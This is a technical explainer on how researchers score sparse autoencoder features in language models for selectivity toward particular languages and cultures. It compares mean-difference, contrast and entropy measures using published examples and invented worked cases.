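# Measuring how selective sparse autoencoder features are for particular groups

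## Sparse autoencoders and texts labelled by group

A sparse autoencoder is a neural network trained on the internal activity of a language model. It represents that activity as a combination of a few parts, called features, chosen from many thousands. Some features respond mainly to text in one language, others to mentions of olive oil, and others to punctuation. In work published mainly in 2025 and 2026, researchers have searched for features tied to particular groups of people, such as the speakers of a language, the inhabitants of a country or the members of a racial group.

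To score each feature in the search, researchers collect texts, label each one with a group, run the texts through the model and record how strongly every feature responds. They then pick one group as the target and use the others as the comparison set. A feature's selectivity is how much more strongly it responds to the target group's texts than to the comparison set's. The result depends on which autoencoder the researchers use, how they summarise a feature's responses across a whole text in one number, and what kind of text they label.

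### Neurons and superposition

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It represents each token as a vector (a list of numbers) and updates that vector in a series of layers. Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google, has 34 layers and vectors of 2,560 numbers (Qian and Scherrer, 2026, *Language Defaults Before Content*). A token's vector at a given layer encodes what the model has computed there about the token and the words before it.

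Many neurons, the units inside a layer that each output one number, respond to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to read such a model one neuron at a time. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes superposition as the likely cause. In superposition, a model represents more concepts than it has neurons by encoding each concept as a combination of neurons.

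For example, a model could represent three concepts with two neurons. Two neurons span a plane, which has room for only two directions at right angles, but the model could place the concepts in three directions 120 degrees apart. Because these directions aren't at right angles, reading off one concept picks up some interference from the others. If only one concept is present at a time, the interference is negative and easy to discard. Most concepts are absent from most tokens, so the interference does the model little harm. But single neurons become harder to interpret, because each one now takes part in representing several concepts. A neuron that responds to Korean text may also respond to something unrelated, and a score computed on that neuron mixes the two.

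### How the autoencoder works

An autoencoder tries to recover the separate directions. It has two steps, which Deng, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, write as follows:

$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc})$$

$$\hat{x} = W_{dec}\,f(x) + b_{dec}$$

The first line is the encoder, which turns the model's vector $x$, with $N$ entries, into a much longer vector $f(x)$, with $M$ entries. Each entry $f_j(x)$ is the activation of feature $j$ on that token. Activations are never negative, because ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. The second line is the decoder, which rebuilds $x$ from the features. Column $j$ of $W_{dec}$ is the direction of feature $j$ in the model's space, and the rebuilt vector $\hat{x}$ is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by its feature's activation, plus a constant.

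During training, the autoencoder minimises a loss with two terms:

$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert f(x) \rVert_1$$

The first term measures the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which grows with the sum of the activations and so favours using few features per token. The number $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty relative to the reconstruction error. Shu and colleagues explain that a high value pushes more activations to zero but loses information, while a low value gives an accurate reconstruction but makes the features harder to interpret.

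Researchers use three main versions of the encoder:

- A ReLU autoencoder sets negative values to zero and relies on the penalty for sparsity.
- A TopK autoencoder keeps the $k$ largest activations on each token and sets the rest to zero.
- A JumpReLU autoencoder learns a threshold for each feature and sets any value below it to zero.

The version matters for scoring because it changes what a zero means. In a TopK autoencoder, a feature can have zero activation on a token because $k$ other features were stronger there. In a JumpReLU autoencoder, a weak but real response becomes zero if it falls below the threshold. Papers do not always make the version clear. Deng and colleagues print the ReLU formula above, but the Gemma Scope autoencoders they use on Google's Gemma 2 models use JumpReLU.

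Researchers hope that each feature will stand for one thing, but training does not guarantee it. In *Steering LLMs for Culturally Localized Generation*, Khanuja, Liu and colleagues (2026) warn that features can still respond to several concepts, though less often than neurons do. The reconstruction is also never perfect. Qian and Scherrer point out that manipulating features cannot change the part of $x$ that $\hat{x}$ leaves out, and a score computed on features misses that part too.

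### Width, layers and position in the model

The number of features, $M$, is the autoencoder's width. Khanuja and colleagues used widths of about 16,000 and 65,000 on Gemma 2 2B, 16,000 and 131,000 on Gemma 2 9B, and 32,000 and 128,000 on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. A wider autoencoder can divide the same information more finely, so a feature for "Asia" at one width may correspond to several narrower features at a larger width.

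Researchers usually train a separate autoencoder for each layer, so identifying a feature takes two numbers. Khanuja and colleagues write 38:10325 for feature 10325 in layer 38 of Gemma 2 9B. This feature responds to olives and olive oil, and in their data Greece, Italy, Spain and Turkey share it. Feature 10325 in layer 37 has no special relation to it. Gemma 2 9B has 42 layers, so even the narrowest set of autoencoders yields close to 700,000 features to score for each group.

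A single layer may also have several autoencoders of different sparsity. From the Gemma Scope collection, Deng and colleagues used the second sparsest autoencoder at each layer, while *Deciphering Cultural Representations in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (Zou, Jiao and Hu, 2026) used the sparsest. A feature number refers to the same feature in both studies only if they used the same autoencoder.

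Researchers must also choose which vector to decompose. Each layer contains an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. Both add their output to a running total called the residual stream. An autoencoder trained on the residual stream decomposes this total, including what earlier layers added, while one trained on the feed-forward output decomposes only what that part of a single layer adds.

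Deng and colleagues chose the residual stream because earlier work had found it more interpretable. Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages*, chose the feed-forward outputs because studies of neurons had located language-specific information there. As a result, a count of language features per layer means something different in each design. If layer 3 adds the information that a text is Thai to the residual stream and nothing erases it, a Thai feature can appear in the residual stream at every later layer. In the feed-forward outputs, a Thai feature at layer 20 means that layer 20 itself added something.

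The autoencoder's training text also matters. Andrylie and colleagues note that the Gemma Scope autoencoders were trained mainly on English data, whereas the one they used for Llama 3.2 1B was trained on a multilingual corpus. An autoencoder trained on little Thai text is likely to learn few features for Thai. Deng and colleagues list the lack of curated multilingual training data as a limitation of their study.

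### From tokens to one number per text

A feature has an activation on each token, but the group label applies to the whole text. Researchers therefore have to combine each feature's activations into one value per text, which is called pooling. Mean pooling takes the average activation, and max pooling takes the largest. The table shows invented activations for two features on one short sentence, with each word as one token.

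| | Many | families | in | Greece | roast | lamb | at | Easter | Mean | Max |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | 12 |
| Feature B | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Feature A responds only to the country's name, while Feature B responds moderately throughout the text. Mean pooling gives both the same value. *Mechanistic Decomposition of Sentence Representations* (2025) describes this general weakness of averages, which cannot distinguish a steady moderate activation from one large spike. Max pooling gives Feature A a value eight times that of Feature B.

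If the sentence opens a 48-token passage that never names Greece again, feature A's mean drops to 0.25. Feature B's mean stays at 1.5, provided the feature keeps responding as before. B is now six times as strong as A by the mean, but A is still eight times as strong as B by the maximum. The choice of pooling can therefore decide which feature ranks first when a single word signals the group.

Max pooling also has a drawback, because a passage about Turkish cooking that mentions Greece once would also receive the full 12 for feature A. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) makes the same point about outliers. Text length also affects the score, since adding tokens can raise the maximum but never lower it.

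Experiments outside this field do not settle which method is better. In *Measuring Concept Content*, which scores texts on environmental, social and governance themes, max pooling did best on the social and governance tasks, but using only the last token did best on the environmental one. In *Latent Terms* (2026), a study of document search with autoencoder features, summing the activations slightly but consistently beat max pooling. *Latent Terms* attributes this to the maximum discarding repeated weaker activations. Neither study concerned groups of people, so they suggest at most that the right method depends on whether the relevant signal is brief or spread out.

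Studies of group features combine token activations in different ways. Khanuja and colleagues use max pooling because the informative token may appear anywhere in a text. Wong, Sajjad and Siddique (2026), in *LangFIR*, average over the tokens of each sentence. Deng and colleagues define their average over all the token vectors of a language together, so a sentence of 60 tokens has twice the weight of a sentence of 30. Zou and colleagues write $f_s(x)$ for the activation of a feature on a whole prompt but do not state how they obtained it from the tokens, which makes their values hard to reproduce exactly.

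The share of texts on which a feature fires at all does not depend on whether each text's activations are summarized by their mean or their maximum. Activations are never negative, so the mean is above zero exactly when the maximum is.

### What the labelled texts contain

The standard source for languages is FLORES, a collection of English sentences with translations into some 200 languages. It is a parallel corpus, meaning that each sentence has the same content in every language, so if a feature responds to the Thai version of a sentence and not to the others, the subject matter cannot be the reason. Deng and colleagues used the first 100 sentences in each of ten languages (English, Spanish, French, Japanese, Korean, Portuguese, Thai, Vietnamese, Chinese and Arabic) to find language features. Andrylie and colleagues covered 15 languages and combined FLORES+, a later version, with two other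 multilingual datasets, PAWS-X and XNLI, for a total of 1,000 to 3,000 examples per language.

Cultures have no equivalent, because a fact about Greek Easter can't be translated into a fact about Indonesia. Researchers use templates and collections of facts instead. Zou and colleagues built the Cultural Probe Corpus from four sources: the World Values Survey, the Pew Global Attitudes Survey, NormAd (a test of how well models adapt to different cultures) and BLEnD (a benchmark of everyday knowledge). It has 1,500 questions for each of 14 cultures: the United States, the United Kingdom, China, Spain, Mexico, Indonesia, South Korea, Greece, Iran, Algeria, Azerbaijan, Ethiopia, Assam and Northern Nigeria. The last two are regions within countries, so the labels are not all at the same geographic level.

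A typical item asks for the most famous traditional sport in a country, with a slot for the country's name. The slot keeps the wording constant across cultures and lets the researchers compare prompts with and without the name. They used GPT-4.1 to turn the questions and answers into statements. They also had ChatGPT write five paraphrases of each question to check whether a feature responds to the meaning or to a particular phrase.

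Khanuja and colleagues started from CANDLE, a collection of short assertions about more than 240 countries and regions. They kept the 22 countries with at least 500 assertions and sampled 100 for each. Many of the CANDLE assertions were trivial, such as the statement that Canadian whisky is made in Canada, so the researchers asked GPT-4.1 for another 100 per country about lesser-known customs. They told it not to mention any country name, nationality, city or famous landmark. After a check by Gemini 2.5 Pro, the set contained 4,334 assertions.

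The original assertions all name their country, because CANDLE was compiled by searching for sentences that mention it. When Khanuja and colleagues selected informative features in Gemma 2 2B from these assertions alone, 14.11% of the features came from layer 0, the earliest. With the added assertions, the figure fell to 0.17%. They think the names probably triggered shallow features for the words themselves. Max pooling would favour such features further, as with feature A above.

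The list of 22 also includes the United Kingdom, England and Scotland as separate countries. A feature for British life responds to all three, so when one is the target, the other two are in the comparison set and lower the feature's measured selectivity. A feature for Thailand doesn't have this problem.

### Text about a group, by its members, and in its language

These corpora attach the label "Greek" or "Korean" to texts for different reasons, and a high score changes its meaning with the reason.

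The Cultural Probe Corpus and the CANDLE assertions are text about groups, so a feature that scores high on them responds to the group as a subject: its name, food, festivals or institutions. The writer need not belong to the group, and a language model wrote roughly half of the assertions that Khanuja and colleagues used. Survey items are a partial exception because residents can supply the answers, though they don't write the questions. Zou and colleagues acknowledge that relying on English text may produce features that reflect a Western view of a culture. A feature can score high whether it reflects detailed knowledge of a country or a stereotype of it.

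FLORES contains text in a group's language, so a feature can score high by responding to script, vocabulary or grammar. The label also covers everyone who uses the language, so the Spanish sentences do not distinguish Spain from Mexico, which are separate cultures in the Cultural Probe Corpus. The sentences are also translations from English, so they do not show what a Spanish or Mexican writer would have chosen to write about.

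Text by members of a group could be, for example, posts by Scottish writers on any subject. A feature could score high on these posts because of their dialect, spelling or habitual references, even if they never mention Scotland. A researcher would need this kind of text to test whether a model detects who is writing, but none of the three corpora was assembled to provide it.

The same feature can therefore rank first on one kind of text and last on another. A feature for the English word "Greece" would rank high on CANDLE but would not activate on an Athenian's complaint about the buses written in Greek. A feature for the Greek alphabet would show the opposite pattern.

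## The difference between mean activations

The simplest selectivity score is a feature's mean activation on the target group's texts minus its mean activation on the other groups' texts. Deng and colleagues proposed it for languages in 2025, called it monolinguality, and wrote it as ν (the Greek letter nu). Zou and colleagues applied it to national cultures the following year.

### A feature for Chinese

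Deng and colleagues began with a preliminary experiment. They ran FLORES sentences in ten languages through Gemma 2 2B and found that some features had a high mean activation in one language and a very low one in the others. Their example is feature 13788 in layer 10, which had these means:

| English | Spanish | French | Portuguese | Arabic | Vietnamese | Thai | Korean | Japanese | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
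| 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.52 | 1.98 | 2.49 | 4.69 | 16.51 |

They turned this pattern into a score with three formulas:

$$\mu_s^L = \frac{1}{|D_L|} \sum_{x \in D_L} f_s(x)$$

$$\gamma_s^L = \frac{1}{K-1} \sum_{I \neq L} \mu_s^I$$

$$\nu_s^L = \mu_s^L - \gamma_s^L$$

Here $s$ is the feature, $L$ is the target language and $K$ is the number of languages. $D_L$ is the set of vectors, one per token, that the model produces at one layer for text in language $L$, and $|D_L|$ is its size. $f_s(x)$ is the activation of feature $s$ on the vector $x$. $\mu$ (mu) is the feature's mean activation in the target language, and $\gamma$ (gamma) is the average of its means in the other $K-1$ languages. The index $I$ runs over those $K-1$ languages.

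For feature 13788 and Chinese, $\mu$ is 16.51. The other nine means add up to 9.86, so $\gamma$ is 9.86/9, or about 1.10, and $\nu$ is 15.41. The feature also has a score for every other language, such as 2.28 for Japanese, −0.16 for Korean and −2.93 for English.

The formula for $\gamma$ averages within each language first and then across languages, so every language counts equally, even if the model splits its sentences into twice as many tokens as another language's.

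Deng and colleagues computed $\nu$ for every feature and every language, ranked the features for each language by $\nu$, and called the highest-ranked ones language-specific. In layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B, the top four features for each language scored far above feature 2000, which they used as a random example. In most languages, the top feature also scored well above the next three, and they concluded that one feature is usually enough to capture a language.

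The top feature's lead is better evidence for this than the comparison with feature 2000. Most features in a sparse autoencoder are off on most tokens, so a random one will nearly always score close to zero. The best four of many thousands would score higher than it even if none of them were related to language.

### The same score for cultures

Zou and colleagues kept the formula and replaced the ten languages with 14 cultures. Their $\mu$ is an average over prompts that explicitly mention the target culture, instead of over tokens. They pair $\nu$ with a second score, the culture-injection effect, which compares prompts with and without that mention.

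Zou and colleagues' example is feature 7016 in layer 20, which has its highest mean activation on prompts about China. Their chart's caption doesn't name the model, and both models they studied, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, have a layer 20, so a reader looking up the feature would have to try both. The chart illustrates the score but doesn't test it, because a feature with one high bar and 13 lower ones scores high by definition. Zou and colleagues nevertheless take the chart as proof that the score is correct. A test would need evidence from outside the formula, such as how the feature behaves on new texts.

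The paper also uses several names for what appears to be one quantity. It gives the formula for the "culture-specificity score" but elsewhere refers to the Cultural Specificity Metric, the Culture Specificity Metric and the Cultural Salience Metric. It gives no separate formula for the other three.

Other papers use the score or close variants of it. *SASFT* (Deng, Wan and colleagues, 2025) uses it unchanged to pick language features in Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen3 models, as part of a method to stop models from switching into Chinese, Russian or Korean mid-answer. *Qwen-Scope* (Qwen Team, 2026), a report on autoencoders for the Qwen models, describes two main ways to find features for steering. One compares each feature's average activation on examples with and without the target property, and the other has a language model describe what each feature responds to. These two works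 are not independent endorsements, since *SASFT* shares authors with the original paper and also comes from Alibaba.

### Distance from the overall mean

The score has a second form that makes its behaviour easier to predict. Let $\bar{\mu}_s$ be the average of feature $s$'s means over all $K$ groups, with the target included:

$$\bar{\mu}_s = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{I} \mu_s^I$$

The $K$ means add up to $K\bar{\mu}_s$, so the means of the other groups add up to $K\bar{\mu}_s - \mu_s^L$. Dividing by $K-1$ gives $\gamma$:

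$$\gamma_s^L = \frac{K\bar{\mu}_s - \mu_s^L}{K-1}$$

Subtracting this from $\mu_s^L$ gives:

$$\nu_s^L = \frac{(K-1)\mu_s^L - K\bar{\mu}_s + \mu_s^L}{K-1} = \frac{K}{K-1}\left(\mu_s^L - \bar{\mu}_s\right)$$

Feature 13788 has an overall mean of 2.637. Chinese lies 13.873 above it, and 10/9 of that is 15.41, as before.

Leaving the target out of the average multiplies every feature's score by $K/(K-1)$, which is 4/3 with four groups and about 1.08 with 14. For a fixed target, sorting features by $\nu$ therefore gives the same order as sorting them by how far the target's mean lies above the overall mean.

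For a single feature, the scores also sum to zero over the groups, because differences from an average always do. So any feature whose group means differ will score above zero for at least one group. A positive score by itself is not evidence of selectivity. For example, a feature that responds to semicolons will have a positive score for whichever language uses the most semicolons. Only the size of the score is informative, and researchers have to judge it against the scores of other features.

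The second form also shows that the subtraction matters when researchers compare features. Without it, a feature that is strongly active on every text in every language would rank near the top of the list for every language. The subtraction doesn't change which group a given feature responds to most, because the group with the highest $\nu$ is also the group with the highest mean.

*Finding Culture-Sensitive Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (Zhao, Choenni and colleagues, 2025) tests a measure similar to this second form on models that take images as well as text. The measure is the absolute difference between a neuron's firing rate for one culture and its average firing rate over all cultures. It therefore uses neurons instead of autoencoder features, and firing rates instead of activation strengths, and it ignores the direction of the difference.

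They warn that a large distance from the mean may reflect a neuron that varies a lot in general rather than one that specialises in a culture. As evidence, they report that 12.27% of neurons in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 9.57% in Pangea-7B have a standard deviation across cultures larger than their mean. The warning is sound, but these percentages don't separate the two cases. A neuron that fires for exactly one of their 25 cultures has a standard deviation about five times its mean, so the percentages also include perfectly specialised neurons.

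### Five invented features

To see what affects the score, suppose that China is the target and that researchers have the same number of texts about China, Japan, Greece and Mexico. For each text, they have one pooled activation for each of five features.

| Feature | When it fires | China mean | Japan mean | Greece mean | Mexico mean | ν for China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | At 10 on half of China's texts | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
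| F2 | At 10 on half of China's texts and half of Japan's | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 3.33 |
| F3 | At 45 on every China text and 40 on every other text | 45 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 5 |
| F4 | At 100 on 5% of China's texts | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| F5 | At 1 on every China text | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

For F2, the other three means average 1.67, so the difference is 3.33. For F3, they average 40, so the difference is 5. F1, F3 and F4 tie for the highest score, although they behave very differently, and F5 has the lowest.

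### Strong activations dominate

F5 fires on every text about China and on no other text, but it has the lowest score in the table because its activations are small. F2 scores more than three times as high, even though its activations don't distinguish texts about China from texts about Japan.

The score depends only on differences between the group means, so adding the same amount to all four means doesn't change it. F3 is F1 with 40 added to every mean, so both features score 5 for China and −1.67 for each of the other groups. Yet F3 is active on every group and only 12.5% stronger on China than on the others.

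How well F3 identifies texts about China depends on how much its activations vary within each group, which the score doesn't measure. In the table they don't vary at all, so a cut-off at 42 would separate China from the rest without error. If F3's activations on individual texts ranged from 20 to 65, the means could still be 45 and 40 and the score 5, but a single text's activation would be weak evidence of its topic.

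The scale of a feature's activations is partly arbitrary. If an autoencoder halved all of a feature's activations and doubled the length of its direction, the reconstruction would be the same but the feature's $\nu$ would be half as large. Training can prevent this by fixing the length of the directions, and a small activation then means a small contribution to the reconstructed vector. Even a small contribution can be a reliable sign of the group, as with F5.

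Activations also differ in size between layers and models. In Deng and colleagues' charts of the top-scoring features, the axis for Llama 3.1 8B ends at 0.1 for the first layer and 30 for the last. For Gemma 2 2B, it ends at 8 for the first layer and 400 for the last. A score of 5 would be very large in Llama's first layer but very small in Gemma's last, so a score can't be interpreted without knowing the layer and the autoencoder. A single ranking over all layers of a model would consist mostly of features from the late layers. Deng and colleagues avoid this by ranking features within each layer.

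### Frequency and strength merge

A feature's mean activation is its firing rate multiplied by its average activation when it fires:

$$\mu = p \times a$$

F1 fires on half of China's texts with an activation of 10, and F4 fires on one in 20 with an activation of 100. Both have a mean activation of 5, so they get the same score.

F1 and F4 are likely to represent different things. F1 could be a fairly general feature for Chinese subjects. F4 is inactive on 95% of the texts about China and might respond to one dynasty or one dish. A researcher who wants to know whether a text is about China would prefer F1, while one looking for detailed knowledge inside the model might be more interested in F4. With 100 texts per group, F4's entire score would come from five texts.

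The published examples have the same ambiguity. Feature 13788's mean of 16.51 in Chinese could come from an activation of about 16.5 on every token, or about 165 on a tenth of them and zero on the rest. In the first case, the feature would track the language throughout a sentence, while in the second it might respond only to a few common characters.

### One strong rival

F2 is exactly as active on Japan as on China, so it is not specific to China. Its $\gamma$ is still two thirds of what it would be if F2 never fired for Japan, because $\gamma$ averages the activation on Japan with the activations on two groups for which F2 does not fire.

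The more silent groups there are, the less the rival matters. If $r$ other groups match the target's mean and the feature is off for the rest, the score is

$$\nu = \mu\left(1 - \frac{r}{K-1}\right)$$

With 14 groups, as in the study by Zou and colleagues, and one rival, F2 would score $5 \times 12/13$, or 4.62, and rank above a feature that fires only for China with a mean of 4.5. Adding unrelated countries to a study thus makes shared features look more selective, even though the features haven't changed.

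Removing the rival has a larger effect. Without Japan in the table, F2 scores 5 and joins F1 at the top. With Japan as the only other group, it scores 0. The whole range from "no preference for China" to "as specific as F1" comes from the choice of comparison set:

| Comparison set | F1 | F2 |
|---|---|---|
| Japan only | 5 | 0 |
| Japan, Greece and Mexico | 5 | 3.33 |
| Japan and 12 groups on which F2 is silent | 5 | 4.62 |
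| Greece and Mexico | 5 | 5 |

F1 scores 5 in every row because no other group activates it. The comparison set matters only for features that at least one other group activates, but such features may be common among languages and cultures with a shared history.

Deng and colleagues found that in layers 7, 9, 10, 11, 14 and 15 of Gemma 2 2B, the second-ranked French feature was also one of the two top-ranked Spanish features. They noticed the overlap because removing French features in some layers also disturbed the model's Spanish. The formula makes such overlap easy to produce. With ten languages, if a feature is equally active in French and Spanish and silent elsewhere, its score for each is 8/9 of its mean activation in that language. If it is equally active in Portuguese too, the score is still 7/9 of that mean. Such a feature can reach the top of two or three lists, and on each list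 it looks like a feature for that language alone. Checking whether the same feature number appears near the top for several groups is a precaution that needs no further computation.

Feature 13788 is a milder example. Its mean in Japanese is 28% of its mean in Chinese, but Japanese lowers the score by only 0.52 because the score averages over nine languages. The feature scores 15.41 against all nine, but it would score 11.82 against Japanese alone and 16.51, its full mean in Chinese, against the four European languages in the set.

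Some researchers compare a group with only one other group. *Causal Language Control in Multilingual Transformers via Sparse Feature Steering* (2025) compares English with one target language at a time on 1,000 translated sentence pairs, and selects the three features with the largest differences in mean activation. With two groups, each feature's score for one is the negative of its score for the other. The paper argues that, with so many pairs, the largest differences most likely reflect core linguistic distinctions and not differences in content. The use of translations supports this, but comparing English with French can't show that a feature is specific to French, because a feature for Romance languages, or for any language other than English, would score just as high.

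This may not matter if the aim is only to move a model from English to French, but it does if the researchers then call the result a French feature. The same problem arises in a set of 14 cultures that includes pairs such as the United States and the United Kingdom, or Spain and Mexico, where each culture has one close relative among the 13 others. A feature that responds equally to the United States and the United Kingdom, and to no other culture, scores less than 8% lower than one that responds just as strongly to the United States alone. A published value of $\nu$ is therefore hard to interpret without the list of groups, and preferably the feature's mean for each group.

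### What speaks for the score

The measure also has advantages. Researchers can calculate $\nu$ from one run of the texts through the model, without further training, and anyone can check it from a short table of means. Its sign shows the direction of the difference. When Zhao and colleagues drop the sign, a neuron with unusually low activation for a culture can rank as high as one with unusually high activation, even though the two should be interpreted differently.

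The score also needs no threshold for deciding when a feature counts as active. F3 fires on every text, so its firing rate is the same for China and the other groups, but its mean activation differs. Researchers still have to decide how many of the top-ranked features to keep.

There is a mathematical reason to include strength as well. Because the decoder is a weighted sum, the average reconstructed vector for a language is the sum of the feature directions weighted by their mean activations, plus a constant. Subtract the average of the other languages' mean vectors and the constant cancels:

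$$\bar{x}^L - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{I \neq L} \bar{x}^I = \sum_s \nu_s^L \, d_s$$

Here $\bar{x}^L$ is the mean reconstructed vector for language $L$, and $d_s$ is the direction of feature $s$. The difference between the target language's mean and that of the other languages equals the sum of the feature directions, weighted by their scores. This holds for averages over tokens, as in Deng and colleagues' study, but not after max pooling.

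The equation also shows why F1 and F3 get the same score. If their directions have the same length, they contribute equally to the average shift from the other countries to China, even though F3 is active on everything. Equal scores are right for a researcher who wants to reproduce that shift inside the model, but the best of the five features for recognising a text about China is F5, which ranks last by $\nu$.

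## Scores based on firing rates, margins and information

The mean-difference score ranks F5 last, but the five alternatives added in the table below all rank it first or joint first. As before, China is the target, and there are equal numbers of texts about China, Japan, Greece and Mexico.

| Feature | When it fires | ν | Normalised contrast | Entropy (nats) | Margin | Mutual information (bits) | AUROC |
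|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | At 10 on half of China's texts | 5 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.29 | 0.75 |
| F2 | At 10 on half of China's texts and half of Japan's | 3.33 | 0.5 | 0.69 | 0 | 0.31 | 0.67 |
| F3 | At 45 on every China text and 40 on every other text | 5 | 0.06 | 1.39 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| F4 | At 100 on 5% of China's texts | 5 | 1 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.53 |
| F5 | At 1 on every China text | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.81 | 1 |

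Low entropy means high selectivity, so 0 is the best value in that column. In the other columns, higher is better.

### Normalised contrast

The mean-difference score depends on the scale of a feature's activations, which is partly arbitrary. Dividing the difference by the sum of the same two means removes the scale:

$$c = \frac{\mu - \gamma}{\mu + \gamma}$$

The result ranges from −1, for a feature active only outside the target group, to 1, for a feature active only on it. Halving all of F5's activations would leave its contrast at 1. F3 falls from joint first to last because its difference of 5 is small compared with its sum of 85. F2's contrast of 0.5 means its $\mu$ is three times its $\gamma$.

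The ratio comes from neuroscience. *Mean-Field Analysis of Orientation Selectivity in Inhibition-Dominated Networks of Spiking Neurons* (2014) describes a version that experimenters often use for neurons tuned to the orientation of a stimulus. They take the response to the preferred orientation, subtract the response to the perpendicular orientation, and divide by the sum of the two. *The Spatiotemporal Organization of Motor Cortex Activity Supporting Manual Dexterity* (2025) uses the same formula to compare a neuron's firing rates in the reaching and manipulating phases of a hand movement. A value of 1 means the neuron fired only during the reach.

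Machine learning researchers adapted the ratio for image-recognition networks as the class selectivity index, which *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) uses. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) describes $\mu$ as a unit's mean activation on the class that activates it most and $\gamma$ as its mean activation on the remaining classes, so the index runs from 0 to 1. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* found that the index is a poor predictor of how much a network's overall accuracy depends on a unit, while *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) found that it predicts reasonably well how much removing a unit reduces accuracy on particular classes.

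Normalising does not solve the problem of a single strong rival. Feature 13788, the Chinese feature from Deng and colleagues' experiment, has a contrast of 0.88 against the nine other languages but only 0.56 against Japanese alone. If $r$ of the $K-1$ other groups match the target's mean and the rest are silent, the contrast is

$$c = \frac{K-1-r}{K-1+r}$$

If one other group shares the feature, this gives a score of 0.5 with four groups in the comparison and 0.86 with 14. Adding unrelated countries makes a shared feature look more exclusive here too.

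Unlike the plain difference, the ratio can also be large for a feature that barely fires. A feature that fires weakly on one token of one text about China, and nowhere else, has a contrast of 1. An autoencoder with many thousands of features will contain many like this, so researchers who rank by contrast need to set a minimum firing rate or mean activation first.

### Firing-rate entropy

Entropy ignores the strength of activations and uses only how often a feature fires. Let $p^k$ be the feature's firing rate in group $k$. Dividing each rate by the sum of the rates gives shares that add up to 1, and the entropy of those shares measures how evenly the firing is spread:

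$$q^k = \frac{p^k}{\sum_j p^j} \qquad H = -\sum_k q^k \ln q^k$$

If the feature fires in only one group, $H$ is 0. If it fires equally often in all $K$ groups, $H$ reaches its maximum, $\ln K$. $H$ is in nats because the formula uses natural logarithms. Raising $e$ to the power $H$ gives an effective number of groups, which is easier to interpret. This number is one for F1, F4 and F5, two for F2 and four for F3.

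F1, F4 and F5 all score 0, although they fire on 50%, 5% and 100% of China's texts. Like the contrast, entropy gives a perfect score to a feature that fires only once. Each feature also gets a single entropy score that doesn't show which group it favors, so researchers have to look up the group with the highest firing rate.

A feature can fire most often on one group but most strongly on another. Andrylie and colleagues found a feature in layer 10 of Llama 3.2 1B, number 97688, that fires mainly on Turkish text but activates most strongly on verb endings in Romance languages. Another, number 32154 in layer 8, fires mainly on Japanese but also activates strongly on parts of Bulgarian words. A score based on firing rates and one based on mean activations could assign such a feature to different languages.

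### Filters for language features

Tang and colleagues introduced the entropy score in 2024 to find language-specific neurons, and called it language activation probability entropy (LAPE). To exclude neurons that rarely fire, they set a minimum firing rate at the 95th percentile of the rates they measured. For Llama 2 70B, this minimum was 0.505, or about half of all tokens.

Andrylie and colleagues adapted the method to autoencoders as SAE-LAPE and found that the same percentile was only 0.0007. Their smallest corpora have about 40,000 tokens per language, so a feature could pass by firing on 29 of them. They replaced the percentile with fixed rules:

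- The feature fires on more than 10% of tokens, and in at least 98% of examples, in at least one language.
- No other language has a firing rate of half the highest rate or more.

The token rule is strict for an autoencoder because a feature must fire roughly 400 times as often as the average feature to pass. The paper's autoencoder keeps 32 of its 131,072 features active on each token, so the average feature fires on about 0.024% of tokens. Of about two million features across the 16 layers of Llama 3.2 1B, 540 met the rules for one of 15 languages, an average of 36 per language. Of the five invented features, only F5 could pass.

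Despite the method's name, entropy has little effect on which features are selected. The paper gives no cut-off for it, and the second rule allows high values. A feature that fired on 20% of Thai tokens and on just under 10% of the tokens in each of the other 14 languages could meet both rules. Its entropy would be 2.69, close to the maximum of 2.71 for 15 languages. The second rule ensures that a feature fires clearly more often in one language than in any other, but most of its firing can still be outside that language.

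The same procedure found 503 features shared by two or more languages. The overlaps broadly follow language families. English shares the largest proportion of its features with German. The Romance languages overlap heavily with one another, as do Russian and Bulgarian. Japanese, Korean and Chinese overlap moderately. Features shared by two to eight languages are mostly in the middle and late layers, while those shared by nine or more are mostly in the early and middle layers.

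SAE-LAPE's requirement that a feature fire on at least 10% of tokens suits languages because nearly every token in a text reflects its language. A feature that tracks Thai can fire throughout a Thai sentence, but far fewer tokens reflect a culture. In a 20-token sentence about Greek cooking, a feature for olives might fire on one token, or 5%, and most sentences about Greece don't mention olives. Even a feature for the word "Greece" would meet the 10% minimum only in very short texts, and it would fail the 98% rule on the assertions that Khanuja and colleagues added, which leave out country names. SAE-LAPE could therefore discard most of the features researchers are looking for if it were applied unchanged to cultures. It would be safer to require that a feature fire in a minimum number of texts.

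The token rule may also exclude some language features. Andrylie and colleagues suspect that their autoencoder splits English into narrower features than it does other languages, so some English features fire too rarely to qualify.

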